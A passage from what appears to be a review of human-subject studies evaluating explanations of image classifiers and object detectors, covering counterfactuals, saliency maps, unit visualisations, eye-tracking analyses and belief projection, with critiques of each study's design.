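Adding a multiple *α* of the weights to the features, so that *z* becomes *z* + *αw*, changes the output by *α*(*w* · *w*). The researchers could therefore choose exactly how far to move the output. Running the network backwards from the new features produces a picture of the altered animal.

The table shows the percentage of people who judged each attribute correctly.

| | Baseline | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
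|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background colour | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| **Overall** | **80.8** | **84.5** | **32.2** |

The baseline group did significantly better than the concept group (p < 0.001). The baseline and counterfactual groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.44), but counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, and also made them more likely to say the background mattered. Averaged across attributes, the counterfactual group had 91% hits and 25% false alarms, compared with 79% and 17% for the baseline group. So the counterfactuals mostly made people more willing to call an attribute relevant.

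Part of the reason is that the counterfactual pictures changed the background slightly. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network to measure the changes on a scale from 0 to 1. The background changed by 0.045 on average, compared with 0.66 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. The size of a change is also a poor guide to a feature's importance. Block shape changed more than colour (0.62 versus 0.44), although the network relied more on colour.

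The concept group scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the explanations must have led people to wrong conclusions. In this group, 81% said the background was relevant, but only 32% said the animal's colour was. Many participants expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and nothing else. One reasoned that if leg position mattered, only the legs and nearby spine would be highlighted, but every image had at least the whole animal highlighted. Highlighting also can't separate colour from shape, as with the red sports car.

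The written answers also show that some participants in all three groups thought a relevant attribute had to fit every image, so a single blue Stretchy was enough for them to dismiss colour. Most of them missed the colour bias. Participants who thought in terms of "more likely" handled exceptions better.

After the test, the researchers excluded nine people from the baseline group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group because their written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. If an explanation confuses people, excluding the most confused ones makes it look better than it is. This makes the concept result more damning and the counterfactuals' small lead less impressive.

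### Was the baseline too well suited to the images?

These results may mean that explanations add little to what people can learn from outputs, or that a sorted grid works unusually well for pictures like these. Every image shows one animal on a plain background, only a few attributes vary, and participants see those attributes named in the questions. In a grid of wildlife photos, hundreds of things would differ between columns, and participants would not be told which ones to check.

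The grid also shows which attributes correlate with the output, not which ones cause it. Round blocks tended to occur with outward legs in the training data, so they would have appeared mostly in the Stretchy columns even if the network had ignored block shape. The 93% of the baseline group who got block shape right may have relied on this correlation alone. Colour was barely correlated with the label except in ambiguous animals, so its role was less obvious from the grid, and counterfactuals helped participants identify it. A stricter test would include an attribute that correlates with the label but has no effect on the network.

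Sixt and colleagues expect their results to carry over at least partly to photographs. They built their images to include a difficulty that real photos share, features that occupy the same place, and argue that a method that fails on these images would probably fail on photos with the same difficulty. This argument is convincing for highlighted concepts, but it doesn't show that every explanation fails on photos. In the husky experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues, several kinds of saliency map worked better than labels alone, and the cue was a part of the scene that a map could highlight.

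The baseline result is also uncertain. In an earlier study with the same grid, the 43 participants who remained after exclusions scored 73.4%, about seven points below the baseline group in the main study. This gap is larger than the one between the baseline and the counterfactuals. The safest conclusion is that neither method was clearly better overall than a well-designed display of outputs on this task, and that future studies need to include such a display.

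### Cues that nobody suspects

A list of attributes can include the right one only if somebody has already thought of it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used a computer to compare explanations and also tested people.

For the computed part, they planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photos. They checked that each network had learned the cue by adding it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes:

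spurious score = share of these pictures that switch to the class with the cue

They called a network "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.10 for every cue and class. They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

When a picture contained the tag, the maps of networks that relied on it resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, with similarity scores from 0.47 to 0.88. For the blurred background, the corresponding scores were only 0.13 to 0.35. However, maps also marked the tag when the network ignored it. On dog photos, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the one that ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have no good reason to think that the network used it.

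The researchers also compared the two networks' maps on pictures without the cue, since a user who doesn't suspect a tag may never test a picture that has one. In the tag experiments, the similarity for three of the four saliency methods was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb. So the maps differed, but a user normally has only one network and can't make this comparison, and a map of a picture without a tag can't highlight the tag.

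In the human part, 200 people judged a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the classifier's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept defined by example pictures that somebody supplies. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

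| Shown to participants | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An effective explanation should lower the ratings for the spurious classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that without a warning, no explanation led people to reject it, and that with a warning, only TCAV did. That is accurate if rejection means a rating below the midpoint. But unwarned people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV scores rated the spurious classifier one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The maps and scores may have made people uneasy without showing them what was wrong. People who saw influential training images gave a 3 in every condition, so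 there is no sign that the images helped them tell the classifiers apart.

The rating is also an indirect measure of whether people found the cue. Someone can spot the tag and still recommend the classifier, perhaps because it is usually right. Sixt and colleagues chose to ask about attributes partly because people in their pilot studies judged a classifier fit for use even though they knew it was biased. Researchers studying unknown cues can't simply show people a list, because the list would reveal the cue. They could first ask people to write down anything suspicious and then show them the list.

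*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing an unknown cue, and introduces a computed score for comparing how well they do so. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not that a person would notice it.

### Predicting what activates a single unit

Other researchers have tested what people know about the parts inside a network. Its intermediate layers contain many units, each of which produces a number, called its activation, that rises when a certain pattern appears in the picture. To see what a unit responds to, a researcher can collect the photos that activate it most. Another method, feature visualisation, starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation. The resulting synthetic images often look like surreal textures or body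 parts.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much people learn from these images about units in Inception V1, a convolutional network also known as GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photos would also strongly activate it, a form of forward simulation in which people predict a unit's activation instead of the classifier's label.

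The photos, included as a simple comparison for the synthetic images, were more helpful. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photos and 82% with synthetic images. They were also faster and more confident with photos. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople.

The new photos came from the two extremes of each unit's range, because the researchers wanted to measure the best performance people could achieve. Participants could also choose correctly without knowing which part of a photo mattered. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, someone who thinks it responds to whole dogs will usually choose the right photo.

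Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, addressed this by adapting counterfactual simulation. They took a photo that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a square patch covered. In one version, the patch was placed to reduce the activation as much as possible, and in the other, to keep it as high as possible. Participants saw both and chose the one that would activate the unit more. In the dog example, they would have to know whether the unit responds to the eyes or to the rest of the animal. The participants were 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers, who served as experts.

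| Reference images | Which photo activates the unit? (% correct) | Which covered photo activates it more? (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50 | 60 |
| Synthetic | 82 | 67 |
| Photos | 92 | 66–67 |

With the covered photos, people did significantly better with reference images than without them, but the kind of image made no real difference. The gain of about seven points is modest. Two simple rules that ignore the unit, such as choosing the version in which the main object is less hidden, got about 63% right. The experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The drop from 92% to 67% does show that people can recognise pictures that activate a unit without being able to say which part of the picture the activation depends on. It isn't an exact measure of missing knowledge, because the tasks differ in difficulty and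 a square patch may cover only part of the important feature.

### Comparing networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used Borowski's task to test whether units in larger and more accurate networks are easier for people to understand. They tested nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. With photos as references, people got about 80% right for every network. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, and photos helped more than synthetic images for all nine.

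These scores depend on extreme test photos. For two of the networks, the researchers also drew test photos from slightly less extreme positions, such as the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photos and came close to chance when they were synthetic. People had learned what the strongest examples looked like but knew little about how the unit responded to other pictures.

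Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the comparison. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photos from the middle of each unit's range, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants' accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, because participants could still rule out the photo that looked like the weak examples.

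In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above what people achieve by elimination, and ViT-B/32's is about 26 points above, so the ranking reverses. Subtracting the elimination scores is a rough correction, but it shows that a three-point lead isn't enough to call one network easier to understand.

The 2026 study therefore replaced the choice between two photos with two other tasks. Participants saw reference images with heat maps showing where a feature appeared. Some then clicked where they expected it to appear in a new photo, and others described it in their own words. Because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, the researchers tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split the classifier's activity into separate patterns.

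The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people for six vision transformers. A click scores 100 at the peak of the new photo's heat map and 50 where the map's value is average. Agreement is the computed similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Network | Learned from | Click score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
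| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four networks trained without category labels, although all five are about the same size. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last on both clicks and agreement, so here too confidence can't replace a test. A weakness of the click score is that it relies on a saliency map as the answer key. Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against maps from another method and got broadly the same order. This makes the ranking more credible, but the individual scores still depend on the maps.

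### From a unit to a decision

A person could understand a unit perfectly and still not know why the classifier chose a label. For example, they may correctly work out that a unit responds to snow, but the network may barely use that unit for the label "wolf". In a simple case, a label's score is the sum of each unit's activation multiplied by a weight. If the snow unit has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.1, it contributes 0.3. If an ear unit has an activation of 1 and a weight of 2, it contributes 2, so the ears matter more even though the snow unit is more active. To explain the decision, a person also needs to know the weights, the other units and the scores of the competing labels.

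In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built a network that supplies this missing information. It breaks its internal activity into concepts and computes its output only from them, so a label's score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions. It can also trace each concept back to the pixels. In one example, the network labelled a basketball photo "volleyball". The trace shows that concepts resembling balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the "basketball" and "volleyball" scores, while other concepts contributed to only one.

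The FaCT user study tested only a small part of people's understanding of which features matter. Thirty-eight volunteers looked at sets of ten images that strongly activated a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the images showed a single, understandable idea. They rated FaCT's concepts well above the individual channels of a comparison network. For some sets, one group saw the relevant pixels highlighted and another saw the plain images. Highlighting raised the ratings, by about half a point for concepts from early layers.

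That increase may be partly regression to the mean. The published comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without highlighting, and each of the ten groups had only about four people. Some of these concepts will have had low ratings by chance, so a second group would probably have rated them higher even without highlighting.

The ratings also don't show whether people interpreted the concepts correctly, since nobody had to name a concept or say where it would appear in a new photo. Nobody had to explain or predict a label either. Counterfactual simulation would suit this network well. A researcher could show people the concepts behind the basketball photo, ask whether the label would change without the jersey concept, and then remove that concept from the network to check.

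## Using eye movements and reaction times

Descriptions, predictions and attribute lists show what somebody has concluded about a classifier, and putting a belief into words can change it. An eye tracker records where people look while they are still working out their answer. Suppose someone is predicting how the classifier will label an image of a husky on snow. If they look at the snow before answering "wolf", they may have learned that the background affects the label. If they look only at the animal's face, they may be assuming that the classifier relies on the animal, as they do.

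When people look at a still picture, their eyes rest on one point for a fraction of a second (a *fixation*) and then jump to another. To make an attention map, researchers place a blurred spot at each fixation and add up the spots. Psychologists have linked eye movements to understanding in other fields. Zheng and colleagues found that people who kept their eyes near the centre of the screen understood multimedia lessons better. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) describes a system that uses eye movements to judge whether a viewer is showing visual expertise. Neither study concerns people's beliefs about an AI, so we can't assume that the link holds there.

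Eye tracking doesn't interrupt people, but they usually know about it, since they have to calibrate the tracker first and may have to keep their chin on a rest. That knowledge may make them study an explanation more carefully than they otherwise would. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) asks whether researchers could measure which parts of an explanation people look at without making them aware of it.

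### From fixations to patterns of looking

An attention map doesn't show the order of fixations. One person may look back and forth between the husky and the ground while another finishes looking at the husky before moving to the ground, and their maps could look the same. *Eye movement analysis with hidden Markov models (EMHMM) with co-clustering* (Hsiao, Lan and colleagues, 2021) presented a method that uses both location and order.

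A hidden Markov model describes a sequence as moves between states that nobody observes directly. Here the states are *regions of interest*, the parts of a picture that a person looks at. The tracker records only the coordinates of each fixation, so the program has to infer which region the person was viewing. The model for one person and one picture contains:

- the regions, each an ellipse that describes where fixations in that region tend to land
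- the probability that the first fixation falls in each region
- the *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of moving from each region to any other or staying in the same one.

The model assumes that the next region depends only on the current one. The program determines the number of regions, so researchers don't have to draw them in advance. One person may have a single region for the whole husky, while another has separate regions for its head and legs.

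An earlier version of the method worked only for pictures with the same layout, such as faces. In wildlife photos, the same spot may show an ear in one picture and sky in the next. Hsiao and colleagues therefore fit a separate model for each person on each picture. A procedure called co-clustering then finds groups of people who looked at each picture in similar ways, and builds a representative model for each group and picture. This assumes that each person's way of looking is fairly consistent across pictures.

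With two groups, A and B, researchers can place each person on a scale between them:

A–B scale = (*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ (|*L*<sub>A</sub>| + |*L*<sub>B</sub>|)

*L*<sub>A</sub> is the log-likelihood of the person's fixations under pattern A, meaning the logarithm of their probability given that pattern. *L*<sub>B</sub> is their log-likelihood under pattern B. A positive score means that the fixations fit pattern A better than pattern B.

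In an invented example, a photo of a husky on snow has two regions, the animal and the ground. People with pattern A explore, and people with pattern B mostly stay on the animal:

| | First fixation on the animal | Move from animal to ground | Move from ground to animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pattern B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

To keep the calculation short, assume we already know the region of each fixation. Dana looks at the animal, the ground, the ground again and then the animal. The probability of this sequence is

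pattern A: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.072

pattern B: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0144

The natural logarithms are −2.63 and −4.24, so Dana's score is

(−2.63 + 4.24) ÷ (2.63 + 4.24) ≈ 0.23

Emil looks at the animal four times in a row. His sequence has a probability of 0.032 under pattern A and 0.656 under pattern B, which gives a score of −0.78. In a real study, the program adds up the log-likelihoods for all the pictures before calculating the score.

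The score shows which pattern a person's gaze resembles more, but not whether it closely resembles either. Someone who stares at the sky throughout might fit both patterns badly and score close to zero.

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable a person's eye movements are. For a single choice with probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. When the eyes are on the animal, the next move has an entropy of 0.97 bits under pattern A and 0.47 bits under pattern B, where 1 bit is the maximum for two options. Researchers calculate the entropy of each whole model and add it up over the pictures. A low total means the person looked consistently. A high total could come from a flexible search or from confusion, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

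### Looking to classify and looking to explain

In *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether people look at pictures differently when they explain a label than when they name the category. Sixty-two people saw 160 photos in 20 categories, such as lemons, zebras and sofas. They first named each photo's category aloud as quickly as they could. They then saw the photos again with the correct labels and typed an explanation of why each label fitted, as if to a very young child.

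In both tasks, the analysis separated an explorative group, who scanned a wide area, from a focused group, who concentrated on part of the picture. Focused people named the pictures slightly faster than explorative people (945 milliseconds compared with 1,015) and about as accurately. People didn't keep the same style across tasks (the correlation between their two scores was .16 and not significant). On average, they looked around much more when explaining than when naming.

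Qi and colleagues suggest that naming a picture requires only enough evidence to decide, while a good explanation covers everything relevant. That is plausible, but participants had already seen the photos once, and typing an explanation takes much longer than naming a picture, so some of the extra exploring may reflect the extra time.

The two groups also wrote different explanations. Two computer vision experts rated how well each explanation would teach a beginner, on a scale from 1 to 7. The explorative group's explanations averaged 4.4 and the focused group's 3.7. But when 124 other people tried to guess the category from the text alone, they got 63% right with the focused group's explanations and 53% with the explorative group's.

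In an earlier report on the explanation task, *Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification*, Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2023) offer a reason. Explorative people used more words for visible features, such as "black and white stripes". Focused people used more words close in meaning to the label, such as "chair" for a sofa, which help readers who already know the category. A statistical analysis was consistent with the idea that how people looked at the images affected their wording, which affected the quality of the explanation. The analysis can't establish that order, because nobody controlled where participants looked, and someone who has already decided to write about stripes will look at the stripes. The groups were also uneven, with 47 explorative people and 15 focused ones.

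### Do saliency maps resemble human attention?

The 2024 study also compared people's attention maps with saliency maps for ResNet-50. The researchers made four attention maps for each photo, one for each combination of task and group. The saliency maps came from Grad-CAM, RISE and a version of RISE that corrects for uneven coverage by its random masks. One measure of agreement was cosine similarity, which treats two maps as long lists of pixel values, *X* and *Y*:

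similarity = (*X* · *Y*) ÷ (‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖)

It is 1 if the maps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they have no highlighted pixels in common.

The saliency maps best matched the attention of explorative people who were explaining. Corrected RISE came closest, followed by RISE and then Grad-CAM. Qi and colleagues point out that RISE hides parts of a picture and records how the output changes, and that people also prefer explanations based on causes they can observe.

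A simpler possible explanation is that explorative people spread their attention widely, and two broad maps can overlap without any similarity in reasoning. The researchers' own control, which compared the attention maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, supports this doubt. The outlines matched the attention maps better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as ordinary RISE. Only corrected RISE did better. An outline contains no information about the network, so much of the agreement may come from people and saliency maps both concentrating on the object.

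Participants in this study explained their own labels, so their eye movements don't show what they would expect from a classifier. A saliency map can also match their attention without accurately showing what the classifier relied on.

### Predicting an object detector

In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of people predicting what an AI would do. The AI was Yolo-v5s, a fast convolutional network from 2020 that detects objects and draws a box around each one. It can miss an object or raise a false alarm by drawing a box around something else.

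The 68 participants, aged 18 to 30, worked with unusual driving scenes. The researchers chose the scenes so that the detector made roughly as many errors as correct detections, with similar numbers of misses and false alarms. Participants went through the following steps:

1. They clicked on every car, bus and truck they could find, which gave a record of their own performance.
2. In forward simulation, they saw 32 scenes with boxes around all the real vehicles. They clicked on the vehicles they thought the detector would find and on anything they thought it would mistake for a vehicle.
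3. In counterfactual simulation, they saw a vehicle that the detector had found, then the same vehicle with a small block of coloured noise over part of it. They judged whether the output would change.
4. In training, they saw 32 other scenes with the detector's correct detections, misses and false alarms in different colours. One group could also switch to a saliency map.
5. They repeated both simulation tasks with new scenes and without maps.

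The table shows how each measure changed. The last column gives the p-value for the difference in change between the groups with and without maps. A value below 0.05 would be significant.

| Measure | Change after training | *p* for the change | *p* for the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of false alarms people predicted | rose | < .001 | .288 |
| Share of the actual false alarms they predicted | rose | < .001 | .845 |
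| Telling detections from misses (*d*′) | none | .244 | .533 |
| Judging the effect of covering part of a vehicle | rose | .009 | .713 |
| Similarity of predicted recall to their own | fell | .011 | .300 |
| Similarity of predicted precision to their own | fell | < .001 | .851 |
| Similarity of predicted recall to the detector's | none | .439 | .798 |
| Similarity of predicted precision to the detector's | none | .375 | .158 |

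*Recall* is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its boxes that contain a vehicle. People got better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering features, whether or not they had seen maps. The study could have missed a small benefit from the maps, but no result in the last column comes close to showing one.

The recall and precision results suggest that people started with belief projection and partly gave it up. They stopped expecting the detector to perform as they had, but their beliefs about its overall performance became no more accurate. Qi and colleagues describe this as an illusory sense of understanding and compare it to the illusion of explanatory depth. But participants never rated their understanding, so the study shows a lack of progress but not overconfidence.

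Some of the apparent learning may also reflect increased guessing, since people guessed more after training and the false-alarm score doesn't penalize wrong guesses. Suppose a set of scenes has ten false alarms. Someone who predicts five and gets two right scores 20%. If they later predict twenty and get four right, their score doubles to 40%, even though only 20% of their guesses are correct, down from 40%.

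The counterfactual result has a similar weakness. Each block covered only a twentieth of the vehicle's box, so the output may have stayed the same for most edits. The paper doesn't report how often the output changed, so people may have improved by learning to answer "no change" more often. Practice could also explain part of the gains, because no group repeated the tasks without training.

The measure of system-level understanding is the cosine similarity between predicted and actual performance across scenes, which ignores the overall level of performance. If the detector's recall in three scenes is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, someone who predicts 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 gets a perfect similarity of 1 despite expecting half the true recall in every scene. The result therefore shows that people didn't get better at telling which scenes the detector would handle well, but they could have formed a better idea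 of its average performance without affecting this score.

### What people's eyes did

In the first task, explorative people scanned a wide area around the centre of the scene, and focused people mainly followed the horizon, where vehicles usually appear. The researchers used these two patterns to score eye movements in forward simulation and training.

The two groups had almost identical scores during training (*p* = .921), so seeing maps didn't noticeably change this aspect of where people looked. People who saw maps looked around slightly more predictably, but the difference in entropy just missed significance (*p* = .053).

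In forward simulation, people's position on the scale was the same before and after training, but their entropy rose in both groups. People whose entropy rose more also improved more at predicting false alarms, though entropy explained only 7% of the differences in improvement. Qi and colleagues call the less consistent looking "more adaptive", which may be too generous, because people whose entropy rose more also tended to end up with a less accurate picture of the detector's precision. These people may have searched more widely and guessed more false alarms, including wrong ones, which would explain both results.

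The researchers also made maps of people's attention and tested how faithful they were to the detector, using a deletion test that replaced the deleted parts of the image with random noise. The attention maps were no more faithful after training than before. In a further analysis, they were about as faithful as the saliency maps, and the two kinds of map tended to score well on the same scenes (*r* = .787 in forward simulation and .531 in counterfactual simulation).

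### Why the maps may have added nothing

Qi and colleagues conclude that people already look at the features the detector uses, so they can work out its decisions from its outputs and learn nothing new from a saliency map. Qi and colleagues expect classifiers to be different, and cite work by Liu and colleagues in which making saliency maps more like human attention made them more faithful for detectors but less faithful for classifiers.

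*Demystify deep learning AI for object detection* compares parts of Yolo-v5s with human attention. The later part of the network, the "neck", resembled people's attention when they were searching for objects, while the earlier part, the "backbone", was closer to their attention when they were just viewing a scene.

The evidence from the driving study is weaker than the correlations suggest. In forward simulation, boxes marked every real vehicle, and in counterfactual simulation a box marked the one vehicle in question. The boxes would have drawn people's eyes to the vehicles whether or not they knew what the detector used. Deletion scores also depend on the scene. If the detector stops detecting a distant car as soon as any part of it is deleted, every map that covers the car will get a good score. A useful control would be a map that fills in the boxes. If its scores correlated with those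 of the saliency maps equally well, the correlation would be weak evidence about human attention.

The maps may also have failed to help because a detector, unlike a classifier, outputs a location as well as a label. The box around a false alarm already shows people which part of the scene the detector mistook for a vehicle, so the output-only baseline contained much of what a saliency map would normally add. The maps added little for misses because they typically highlight nothing for an object that the detector didn't find.

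The contrast with classification isn't clear-cut either. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues as evidence that maps help with classifiers, but the maps in that study improved predictions only slightly. Colin, Fel and colleagues found that maps helped with huskies but not with foxes, and both tasks involved classifiers. Whether maps help may depend on whether the AI relies on something people wouldn't expect. To test this, researchers could train one detector to rely on vehicles and another to rely on the shadows beneath them. If Qi and colleagues are right, saliency maps should help people predict the second detector but not the first.

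### Reaction times on small pieces of a picture

Reaction times also provide evidence without requiring people to describe anything. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues used them to test how much people can recognise from the regions a saliency map highlights. They blacked out all but the 5% of each picture that a map ranked most important.

The visible parts came from four sources. Two were Grad-CAM and XRAI (which scores whole patches of a picture), applied to a ResNet-152 trained to label scenes. The other two were the eye movements of 25 people, recorded in an earlier study, and the outlines those people drew around the area they considered most important.

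The experiments used 60 pictures of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. In each trial, a participant saw a label for one second, then part of a picture, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. In the first experiment, the 24 participants could often answer by elimination, since a dark square is unlikely to come from a desert. In the second, with 24 new people, every wrong label named the most similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The table shows average reaction times in milliseconds and error rates from the second experiment.

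| Source of the visible 5% | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 900 ms, 4.0% | 1,026 ms, 6.2% | 1,014 ms, 12.9% |
| People's drawings | 828 ms, 4.2% | 995 ms, 9.0% | 947 ms, 10.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 1,059 ms, 15.0% | 976 ms, 6.0% | 1,002 ms, 15.0% |
| XRAI | 947 ms, 7.5% | 1,292 ms, 16.2% | 1,088 ms, 19.4% |

Neither saliency method was better on all the images. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, which is easier to recognise. In dining rooms, it tended to show the dishes on the table, while XRAI picked out chair seats or windows. A study that used only pictures of objects would have favoured XRAI.

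Reaction times are especially useful when people make few mistakes. For objects, the error rates for gaze and drawings were nearly the same, but people responded significantly faster to the drawings. Researchers need to measure both reaction times and errors, because people can respond faster by being less careful. With XRAI's indoor scenes, people were slower and also made more errors, so a trade-off between speed and accuracy can't explain the result.

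In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each part showed its category. The ratings followed the same general pattern as the reaction times and errors.

The researchers then gave the same parts to the network. For objects, the right category was among its top five predictions for 80% of the drawings, 50% of the XRAI parts, 35% of the gaze parts and 30% of the Grad-CAM parts. For indoor scenes, the right category was never in the top five. People had done about equally well with the gaze parts and the drawings, so the network can have difficulty with parts that people recognise easily.

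Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered fragments and sharp edges of the gaze parts interfered with the network's classifications. The black covering may also have interfered, as it can in deletion tests. When the researchers uncovered more of the indoor scenes, XRAI overtook the other methods once about 25% of the picture was visible, so its poor result with people might not hold for larger parts.

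This procedure measures whether people can recognise a scene, not whether they understand the network. A faithful map of the husky classifier would leave a patch of snow visible. People would be slow to recognise a husky from it and make many errors, even though the patch shows what the classifier relies on. To measure understanding, researchers could show the same patch and ask which label the *classifier* would give.

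### The limits of looking

The main objection to eye tracking as a measure of understanding is that looking at a region doesn't reveal what a person believes about it. Someone may look at the snow because they think it determines the label, or because they are checking that it doesn't matter. Someone who looks at a husky's ears may be identifying the animal for themselves before thinking about the classifier. Like a saliency map, a fixation can't separate a region's shape from its colour.

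People can also use part of an image without looking straight at it. Müller and colleagues note that people grasp the meaning of a scene in an instant. A participant could therefore notice that the background is white and correctly predict "wolf" without moving their eyes from the animal's face.

In the driving study, people's attention maps were about as faithful as the saliency maps, yet people didn't learn to tell which vehicles the detector would miss. Their answers about covered features improved after training, but their attention maps became no more faithful. Eye movements alone would have revealed neither the failure nor the improvement.

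A more informative test would compare the same person's eye movements as they answer two questions, such as "What animal is this?" and "What will the classifier say?" If the person looks at the ground much more for the second question, they probably don't expect the classifier to decide as they do. The photos and viewing time would have to be the same for both questions, and half the participants should start with each. To find out what participants think matters about the ground, the researcher would still need their predictions for photos such as the husky on white sand.

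The meaning of eye movements can also change when an AI is involved. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, had 54 people judge whether written claims were true, with correct AI advice, incorrect advice or none. People were more confident with advice, even when it was wrong. They looked at the evidence more with incorrect advice than with correct advice.

The researchers then trained several programs to estimate people's mental effort, their confidence and whether they had answered correctly, using only eye movements and pupil size. They tested each program on people it had not seen before. Most of the programs predicted whether an answer was correct with about 79% accuracy. A program that always predicted a correct answer would have done just as well, because participants were right about 79% of the time. Sun and colleagues nevertheless interpret the result as robust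 information in the eye data. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the programs scored between 0.49 and 0.62 for correctness, at most 0.69 for effort and at most 0.67 for confidence.

The programs' performance also depended on whether people had received advice and whether it was correct. The task used text, so the numbers don't apply to image classifiers. But researchers who compare people with and without saliency maps could face the same difficulty, since a map gives people something extra to look at and may change how they search the picture.

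## Cognitive models of how people interpret an explanation

A cognitive model tries to explain why a saliency map changed someone's prediction of the classifier's label for one photo but not for another. A fidelity score shows only how often they predicted the labels correctly, and an eye tracker shows only where they looked. A cognitive model describes the mental steps between seeing an explanation and giving an answer, precisely enough to produce a number for every image. For example, it might predict that 84% of people will expect the label "quill" for one photo and 35% for the next. If people's answers don't follow this pattern, something in the model is wrong, even if its average prediction is right.

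Developers could use a good model to discard poor explanations before they recruit any participants. Its predictions would have to hold for new people and new images, which is harder than matching the data used to build the model.

### Evidence for belief projection

Models of how people interpret explanations of image classifiers start from belief projection, which Yang and colleagues tested in 2021 using example pictures. Each of 631 crowd workers saw 150 photos and chose which of two labels a version of ResNet-50 had given. One label was always correct, and the network had mislabelled 100 of the photos. Participants never learned whether their predictions were right.

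The 76 people who saw no explanation predicted 85.3% of the network's correct labels but only 32.5% of its mistakes. These rates are closer to perfect projection (100% and 0%) than to guessing (50% for both).

Familiarity with the categories made the pattern stronger. Seven raters judged whether they could tell each pair of categories apart. On pairs that were easier to tell apart, participants were better at predicting the network's correct labels and worse at predicting its mistakes. Projection implies this result, since people can only project a label if they know which one they would give.

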